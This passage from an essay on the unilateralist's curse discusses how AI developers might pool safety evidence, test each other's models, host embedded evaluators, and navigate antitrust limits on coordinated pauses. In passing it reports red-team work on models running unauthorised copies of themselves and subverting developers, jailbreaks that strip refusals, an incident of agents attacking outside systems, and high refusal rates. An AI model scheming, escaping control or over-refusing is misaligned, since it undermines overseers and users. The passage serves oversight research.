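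Dietrich and Spiekermann then prove two theorems about how a majority can approach this limit as the group grows. Without discussion, it is enough for each person to have each source with a probability safely above 2^(−1/k). With five sources this threshold is 87%, the level at which a person is as likely as not to have all five. Few real groups are so well informed. With discussion, people get a second chance to acquire each source. The chance of missing it both times, (1 − access) × (1 − absorption), must stay safely below 1 − 2^(−1/k), or about 13% for five sources. People who start with each source only 20% of the time can meet this condition if they absorb 85% of what others share, since 0.8 × 0.15 = 12%. This second theorem also requires members to keep contributing as the group grows.

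However, there are only a handful of AI developers, and sharing cannot supply evidence that none of them has. If each of five companies has a 20% chance of holding a particular source of evidence, there is a 33% chance that none of them holds it. More testing might fill such a gap, and so might a discussion that leads someone to a new idea.

Discussion also lets companies combine their evidence, which averaging their estimates does not. Two findings may matter much more together than separately. Suppose one company finds that a model can plan an intrusion into a computer network but refuses to carry it out, and another finds an easy way to remove such refusals. If neither company is especially worried by its own result, their average estimate will be reassuring, although anyone who saw both results would be alarmed. Companies must therefore share their reasons as well as their conclusions.

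Discussion can also make a group less accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated many combinations of access, sharing and absorption, and identified five harmful types of discussion. In the first, people begin with separate pieces of evidence that a vote already combines well. In the second, few people share but many listen. In the third, people are much more willing to share some sources than others, and in the fourth, they are much more willing to absorb some than others. In the fifth, a few members do most of the sharing. All five do harm because a few pieces of evidence come to influence too many people. In one example, the only source a group shares is misleading. Everyone absorbs it, and a correct majority becomes an incorrect one, even though the group's evidence as a whole pointed to the right answer.

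These results concern majority votes, so not all of them apply to the unilateralist's curse. When companies begin with separate evidence, discussion may make a vote that already worked well less reliable. But when companies act alone, discussion would still draw the most optimistic estimate towards the others. Selective sharing remains dangerous in either case, because a developer that circulates only its favourable test results raises everyone's estimates together, and its peers' agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

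Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that everyone share a substantial part of what they know and that all types of evidence be equally easy to share and absorb. Their simulations support their conjecture that such discussion improves group decisions, but they do not claim to have proved it. Members need not contribute equally, which suits AI developers because the company that built a model will have most of the evidence about it.

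The participants may also agree in public without changing their minds. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) summarizes an experiment by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, in which groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The groups were more willing than individuals to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit the greatest number, but their members returned to their earlier views once they were alone. If developers behaved like this, a consensus reached at a meeting would have little effect on what each did later. The groups also felt less stress than individuals after judging the dilemmas. Developers who deliberate together might likewise become more comfortable with a release that harms some people for the sake of a larger benefit.

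### What a developer would have to share

Before a release decision, collective deliberation would require a developer to share with its peers the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse, including the unfavourable ones, and reports of any incidents during training or internal use. The developer would also have to share its safety argument, which is its reasoning from this evidence to the conclusion that a release is acceptable, and an explicit estimate of the remaining risk. It would need to explain the benefits it expects as well, so that its peers could correct its estimate of V.

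*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows what part of such a package could look like. It assesses the risk that the company's models will, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The published argument gives peers something definite to criticise, though a probability or a range would be easier to combine with their own estimates. But the report covered models that Anthropic had already deployed, so criticism came too late to affect their release.

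The peers would need the material early enough to repeat important tests and reply while the developer could still change its plans. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the last weeks before a release are too late. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, notes that until recently outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. They also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not examine. Apollo argues that testing just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

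Before a scaling decision, the developer would have to share the planned size and purpose of the training run, the capabilities it expects and the evidence from earlier models. Nobody can test a model that doesn't yet exist, so the discussion would depend more on forecasts and the safety argument. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. Peers could examine the evidence for each claim about the current model before its developer began training a larger one. However, plans for future models are among a company's most valuable secrets,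 and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another about them.

### Testing each other's models

The closest two leading developers have come to publicly checking each other's judgment was an exchange in the summer of 2025. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results on 27 August.

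The two sets of tests revealed different weaknesses. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for false statements, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. The Claude models were also worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

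OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests partly because some of them covered unfamiliar situations, such as whistleblowing. In the model's terms, the companies' errors are less correlated when two teams design their tests separately. The exchange also showed why a score needs an explanation. In one jailbreak scenario, the original score would have misled a peer that saw nothing else, because the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes.

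The exchange came too late to serve as collective deliberation, however. Both companies had already released all the models they tested, and the exchange did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, before the results appeared. OpenAI's report examined what models tend to do in deliberately difficult situations. It did not estimate how likely harm was in the real world, so it offered no estimate of V to compare. The exchange did show that rivals can test each other's models without giving away the weights, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. The same method could work a few weeks before a release.

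### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a more permanent channel. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about the risks of frontier AI.

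The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members may share under the agreement: weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping to make biological weapons. The last category is the most relevant to a release decision, because a member that discovers a dangerous ability could warn the others before they release models with the same ability. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the arrangement with concrete improvements in its members'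 safety and security.

The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information, including better safeguards, safety research and model evaluations. Deciding whether to release or train a model is not one of them, although members may use the information to inform internal safety policies, which could indirectly affect such a decision. The agreement covers evidence of danger but not of benefit, so members cannot use it to discuss the whole of V. Members share information throughout the year, and the Forum's description does not tie this sharing to a coming release or training run. A member may therefore receive a warning before a decision, but only if another member has one and chooses to send it.

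The Forum has good reasons for the narrow scope. It warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a loss of competitive advantage, and it thinks a clear and limited purpose makes them more likely to keep taking part. It also separates voluntary sharing from incident reports, which usually go to a public authority, so a regulator may learn of a serious incident at one company when other companies do not. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public and may have no means of enforcement, so outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. But the same post suggests that a private channel could persuade companies to share sensitive safety research that they would not publish. A private channel is also the best available way to handle information that is dangerous to spread.

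### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some developers have let outside evaluators work within their offices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer give such a team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

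In a small trial earlier in the year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining that he was an evil version of Claude and looking for ways to run an unauthorised copy of the model without getting caught. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a larger arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

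OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Their access differs considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers during training, testing or internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

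Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

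Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House accord.

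Embedded evaluators come closer than the earlier channels to seeing the right evidence at the right time, because they can examine models during training and internal use. But rival developers learn only what the evaluators publish, and Transluce's terms rule out publishing results about unreleased models, the results that would matter most to a rival's scaling decision.

An evaluator that advises only one company helps less than companies that advise one another. Suppose each of five companies has its own evaluator, whose estimate is as reliable as the company's and independent of it, and each company acts on the average of the two. At V = −1, the chance that at least one company wrongly goes ahead falls from 57.8% to 33.6%. If the same evaluator advised all five, the chance would fall to about 24%, because the shared advice would make their estimates more similar. Both figures are well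 above the 1.3% for full pooling. METR's work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is a step towards a common adviser. If both companies agreed, METR could in principle compare their evidence without showing either company's secrets to the other.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, a quarterly report may appear after a rival has made its decision, so urgent concerns would have to reach other developers as well as the company's own board. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The terms Transluce has published do not require OpenAI to delay a release or a training run until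 the evaluators have reported.

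## What competition law allows rival developers to share and to agree

AI developers who compare evidence before a release are also competitors, and a promise between competitors to hold back a product can be illegal even if everyone who made it was worried about safety. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The offence requires an agreement, so two companies that promise each other to delay a model may break section 1, while a company that decides by itself to delay one doesn't, however long the delay.

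### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Read literally, section 1 would ban almost any business contract, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing how much an agreement helps competition against how much it harms it. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. In those cases a court asks only whether the companies made the agreement, not why. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives output restrictions as the standard example of what the law aims to prevent. These are agreements between competitors to limit the production, development or availability of their products.

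Competitors who agree to restrict output can harm customers without discussing prices. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, people will pay more for each loaf. A coordinated pause in AI development also restricts output, whatever its purpose. If five AI companies agree not to release better models before June, their customers keep paying for the old ones, and no company needs to fear that a rival will win those customers over.

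In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limit on how many football games its members could televise. The Court said that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the more lenient rule of reason because college football cannot exist without some agreement between teams. It still struck the limit down. AI developers could cite the case to ask for the rule of reason, but they would have trouble showing that their products also depend on cooperation between rivals, since each company already sells its models without it.

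*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more direct obstacle. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor and dangerous engineering, and the Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who say that racing forces them to cut corners on safety make much the same argument, so they could lose even under the rule of reason. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the judgment arguably prevents officials from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition, and fears that an exception for safety would lead to exceptions for many other social aims.

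Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards AI, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. This is a difference of degree, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Developers would have a stronger defence if they could argue that an arrangement is good for competition. Common safety tests, for example, could help customers compare products and so encourage companies to compete on safety. An agreement to stop work would be much harder to defend in this way.

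### A pause that begins with a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. Under this proposal, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers stop working on similar models once they learn of the failure. The developers then investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe. They resume work when the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set in advance.

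Because one failure stops everyone, the scheme makes a bad release less likely but a needless pause more likely. Suppose five models are all safe, and each has a 15.9% chance of failing its test by mistake, the same as a single actor's error rate in the basic model. The chance of at least one false alarm is 57.8%. If the others paused only after two failures, the chance of a needless pause would fall to 18.1%, but they would also respond more slowly to a real danger. A quick and reliable investigation would reduce the harm from false alarms under the one-failure rule.

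The legal risk depends on what binds the companies to stop. In the first version of the scheme, each company decides alone, under public pressure. Felstead sees little risk in this, because there is no agreement. He also accepts Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads.

A promise that one company makes on its own can later become an agreement with a rival. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and the resulting arrangement might count as an agreement to restrict output.

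In the second version, the companies formally promise one another to pause when a model fails. This promise commits them to reducing the supply of their products, so a court might condemn the agreement per se, without considering the danger that led to it.

In the third version, the companies make no direct promises to each other. Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and tells them when to pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but points out that one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. American courts have also sometimes found a single conspiracy among competitors who dealt only with a common intermediary, if each joined on the understanding that the others would. A developer would probably want to know that its rivals would join before it signed, since otherwise it might pause while they carried on.

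The main difficulty is that the terms that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and that each company must be able to check that the others have stopped. A penalty for cheating would give companies more reason to keep their promise. But a contract with all these terms would give a court written evidence of who agreed to restrict output, for how long, and what penalty they would face if they broke the agreement. Companies could leave less evidence by relying on a vague understanding, but each would then have less reason to trust the others. Better technology for verifying a pause would not solve this problem.

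A company's lawyers may advise against a pause even if they expect to win in court. Felstead lists the risks: years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, further class actions, and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal authorities choose not to.

In September 2026, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that this would give customers less for their paid subscriptions.

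The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, as an offer and Altman's public reply as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver, official permission to depart from antitrust law, as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their allegations are unproven, and public support for the same idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But the case gives companies a reason to avoid even asking in public what the law allows.

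### Sharing findings without agreeing on limits

Companies run much less legal risk when they exchange safety findings than when they agree on release dates or limits on training. They can test each other's models, report incidents and compare methods while each still decides for itself what to sell. A court would normally judge such cooperation under the rule of reason, and could count better products and faster research in its favour.

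Congress drew a similar line in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research. The act requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. But the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. It could therefore protect the research that leads two companies to conclude that a model is dangerous, but not their agreement to withhold it.

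The distinction between sharing evidence and agreeing on conduct matters less for the unilateralist's curse than for a race. Companies that pool all their evidence prevent most wrongful releases, even if they then decide separately and promise one another nothing. In a race, companies that agree about the danger may still be tempted to move first, so they have more need of a binding promise. Competition law therefore gives companies more room to correct honest mistakes than to restrain their rivalry.

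Competition law limits sharing as well as agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats the exchange of commercially sensitive information as a separate legal concern. If rivals tell one another when they plan to release their next models, each can delay without fear of losing customers, even though none has promised to delay. If they all then delay, a court may infer an agreement.

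Before a release decision, a company can largely avoid this problem by sharing what its model can do, how it tested the model and which safeguards failed, but not its release date or prices. Findings are harder to separate from plans before a scaling decision, because peers would need to assess the size, purpose and timing of the training run. An outside evaluator could see those plans and pass on only the safety findings, but the other companies would then have less evidence to check the evaluator's conclusions.

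Legal caution may already have reduced what companies share. The exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models that the companies had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Both may be right, since companies can be too cautious about lawful research and still have good reason not to agree to a pause.

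### Guidance, waivers and safe harbours

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, used to publish guidelines on collaboration among competitors. These described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them.

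By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI companies. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. That explanation would help companies plan, but guidelines do not bind courts or stop private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing.

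A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a specific plan. Several of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, favoured this option in November 2026. Most of them opposed a statutory exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well.

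Developers have asked for more legal room to coordinate. In the second step of his September plan, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. He calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Constantin describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety conversations, which governments would have to permit but would not need to join. A waiver for conversations alone would not cover the limits on progress that Amodei also proposes.

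Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* that OpenAI asked Congress that month whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law. But Stan reports that Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation, and that OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

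Officials in Washington have resisted the companies' requests. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, who had earlier supported the guidelines, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect their own market.

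Congress could create a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects conduct meeting set conditions. Felstead proposes two. The first would amend the joint research act to permit output restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and reviewable, and only specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger it. The second would follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. This proposal would protect companies that warn one another about a model, but not companies that agree to pause.

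Congress could also require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified capability level. This resembles another version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Government enforcement would also reduce the need for companies to trust one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

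Even with a waiver from the US government, companies that also sell in Europe would have to comply with EU law, which bans agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet certain conditions. Until 2004 companies could ask the European Commission for an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether they qualify and defend that judgment if challenged. Constantin reports that the EU has since written only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and that it covers sustainability. It would not protect an AI safety pause, and as of mid-September no one had asked the EU for such protection.

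### The danger of strengthening powerful groups

Antitrust law relies on companies defecting from agreements with their rivals. A cartel often fails because one member cuts its prices or sells more than its share, which benefits customers. Under the principle of conformity, however, a company that disagrees with all the others should hesitate before acting alone. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues warn that this could strengthen groups that are already powerful. Their example is an imagined cartel of mafia bosses that survives only as long as no boss leaves.

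The basic model shows how large this danger can be. Suppose a joint pause is worth −1 to the public, but relief from competition makes it look half a unit better to each of five companies. If the pause needs all five and each judges it alone, they all join only 0.3% of the time, because one company's doubts are enough to prevent it. If they pool their estimates and follow the average, they adopt the harmful pause 13.2% of the time. With a full unit of shared bias, the figures are 3.1% and 50%. Pooling does not cancel a bias that all the companies share, and it means that one doubtful company can no longer block the pause.

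Some critics think this interest explains the developers' requests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the proposed exemption "a ruse", though they also discuss how to organise AI safety talks until Washington takes the lead. A slowdown could suit the leading companies by sparing them the cost of the race and making their positions more secure. It could also reduce their revenue and let companies outside the agreement catch up, so a commercial motive alone does not show that the safety case is false.

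In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but rejects the idea that the industry can regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that fines back up their work. Evaluators paid by a developer may be reluctant to criticise it, and those who earn much less than its staff may soon apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

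The same weakness would affect the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme if the companies chose and paid it. But Karpf's argument supports public oversight more than unrestricted competition, since he also calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If a public authority set the conditions for a pause, chose the auditor and could end the pause, the companies would be less able to use the pause for their own benefit. They would also need far less protection from antitrust law, because they would be following a public rule rather than an agreement among themselves.

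## Letting peers' views change one's own estimate

Epistemic deference means revising one's own estimate in light of what one's peers think or would think. It requires no agreement with them. If a company learns that its rivals expect a release to do harm, becomes less sure of its own view and decides to wait, it has acted by itself. It therefore runs much less legal risk than companies that promise one another to pause.

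Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways an actor can use its peers' opinions to revise its own estimate. In the first, the actor knows those opinions, perhaps from public statements, and treats them as evidence. In the second, it doesn't know them but works out what they would have to be in the case where its choice is decisive, when nobody else would go ahead.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under strict conditions, two people who follow the rules of probability cannot knowingly disagree. Each starts with a *prior*, the probability they give to some claim before seeing any evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability they give it afterwards. If they have the same prior, and their posteriors and their rationality are *common knowledge*, their posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge when each person knows it,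 each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose two companies share a prior, and it is common knowledge that company A puts the chance that a release would do harm at 30% and company B puts it at 60%. Then both companies know they are in some set of possible situations, and in every situation in that set, A's evidence leads it to 30% and B's leads it to 60%. A's evidence divides the set into cases, each with a 30% chance of harm, so the chance across the whole set is 30%. B's evidence divides the same set differently, and by the same reasoning the chance across the whole set is 60%. But companies with the same prior must give the whole set the same chance of harm, so the two estimates cannot both be common knowledge.

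Neither company has to reveal its evidence. If A hears B's figure and still says 30%, B learns that A's evidence must be fairly strong, and should move towards A. They can keep exchanging revised figures until they agree. No company would then be more optimistic than the rest, so the unilateralist's curse would disappear.

However, companies that agree are not necessarily right. Suppose a model is dangerous if exactly one of two tests is positive, and safe otherwise. Two companies each know the result of a different test, and each result is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the other. Both companies then put the chance of danger at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but if they shared their test results, they would know whether the model is dangerous.

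Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem helps much in practice. They consider the assumption of identical priors especially problematic and point out that whatever makes evidence hard to share can also make honest estimates hard to share. Both problems affect AI developers. People often join companies whose general view of AI they already share, so companies start from different priors. What a company says it believes may also reflect what it wants its competitors to do.

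### Equal weight or standing firm

Philosophers have debated how far people should change their estimates when someone they regard as an *epistemic peer* disagrees with them. An epistemic peer is someone who has equally good evidence and is equally good at judging it. In a well-known example by David Christensen, friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and another is confident that each owes $45. If neither has a better record at arithmetic, it seems that both should become much less sure.

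Adam Elga generalised this into the *equal weight view*. Before considering the question, each person should estimate their chance of being right if the two disagree. For true peers that chance is one half, and discovering that they do disagree should not change it. Otherwise people could conclude that they were the better judge merely by counting each disagreement as the other's mistake.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. If one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other has made a mistake, the evidence still supports the first person's conclusion, but the view requires both to move to the middle. Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but denies that it must always count for as much as one's own assessment. Defenders of equal weight reply that people who have made a mistake usually feel as sure as people who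 haven't, so advice to stand firm after reasoning well is hard to follow.

In the restaurant example, neither diner is more likely than the other to have made the mistake. In the unilateralist's curse, however, a company deciding whether to stand firm against four rivals that all oppose a release is the most optimistic of the five, and in the basic model the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 too high. Its position in the group is therefore evidence that its estimate is too high, even if it cannot find any fault in its reasoning. This favours giving the rivals' estimates something close to equal weight.

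A company can give its own estimate some extra weight without doing much damage. Suppose each of five companies gives its own estimate as much weight as the other four combined. At V = −1, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 12%, compared with 57.8% if they ignore one another and 1.3% if all five estimates count equally.

Deciding who counts as a peer is difficult. Elga noted that people who disagree about a contested moral question usually disagree about many related ones too, and so may not regard each other as peers. A developer that thinks a rival is wrong about regulation, safety research and the pace of progress could dismiss the rival's view of a release in the same way. It would then listen only to companies that already agree with it. The accuracy of a rival's past forecasts is a better test of its judgment.

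Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can also produce an estimate that differs from the average of the two probabilities. Suppose two companies each start at 50% and, after testing, each become 80% sure that a model is safe. If their tests were independent, the combined evidence supports about 94%. If both companies saw the same test, the evidence supports only 80%. A developer therefore needs to know roughly what its peers' opinions are based on, even if it cannot see their evidence.

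### What the decisive case reveals

An actor that knows none of its peers' opinions can reason like a careful bidder, who avoids the winner's curse by asking what the item would be worth if their own bid won and lowering the bid accordingly. Economists call this *bid shading*. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same correction in a unilateralist situation. An actor should ask what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest and everyone else opposed it. Only this case matters, because the actor's choice makes no difference if somebody else would go ahead anyway.

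Bostrom and colleagues add a prior to the basic model to work out how cautious the actor should be. Before anyone studies the initiative, its value V follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so it is as likely to be good as bad. Each actor's estimate is V plus an independent error with the same distribution. Because the error varies as much as V does, an actor should halve its estimate, so an estimate of 1 implies an expected value of 0.5. A lone actor should still go ahead whenever its estimate is positive, so its *action threshold*, the estimate above which it should go ahead, is zero.

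Now suppose that each of N actors goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a common threshold T. Write φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ for the probability of falling below a given point on it. If the true value is V, each of the others holds back with probability Φ(T − V), so all of them hold back with probability Φ(T − V)^(N − 1). An actor with estimate x that considers only the decisive case should therefore give each possible value of V a weight of

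φ(V) × φ(x − V) × Φ(T − V)^(N − 1)

The first factor is the prior, the second is the actor's own evidence, and the third is what the others' restraint reveals. The actor should go ahead if the average value of V under these weights is positive. At the right threshold, an actor whose estimate is exactly T has no reason to prefer either option, so the average must be zero:

∫ V × φ(V) × φ(T − V) × Φ(T − V)^(N − 1) dV = 0

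The same T is also the shared threshold with the best expected result for the group. Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Solving the equation gives 1.13 for five actors and 1.51 for ten.

| Number of actors | Action threshold | Naive actors go ahead, V = −1 | Actors using the threshold go ahead, V = −1 | Actors using the threshold go ahead, V = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
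| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 40.4% | 10.0% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82.2% | 5.9% | 97.4% |

Five actors that use the threshold bring about a harmful initiative half as often as a lone actor, and they also miss a good one less often. A group that uses the right threshold becomes more accurate as it grows, because each additional actor is another chance to find strong evidence that an initiative is good. A group of naive actors becomes more dangerous as it grows. Sharing all their evidence would serve the five actors better still, since they would then undertake a harmful initiative 1.3% of the time and a good one 98.7% of the time, but the threshold works without any communication.

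An actor whose estimate is exactly 1.13 would, on its own evidence, expect the initiative to be worth about 0.57. Once it also accounts for the other four actors' restraint, it would expect the initiative to be worth zero.

How much the other four actors' restraint reveals depends on how they decide. If they were naive, their restraint would mean that all four had negative estimates. That would be such strong evidence against acting that the fifth actor should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeded about 3.3. If the other four would never act, whatever their estimates, their restraint would provide no evidence, and the fifth actor's threshold would be zero. A threshold of 1.13 is consistent because it is right for each actor when the others use it too.

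The threshold is lower when actors' errors overlap, because peers who share most of an actor's errors provide less of a check on that actor. If half the variance of the errors is common to all five actors, the threshold falls from 1.13 to about 0.8. The lower threshold does not justify less caution, because the common error remains.

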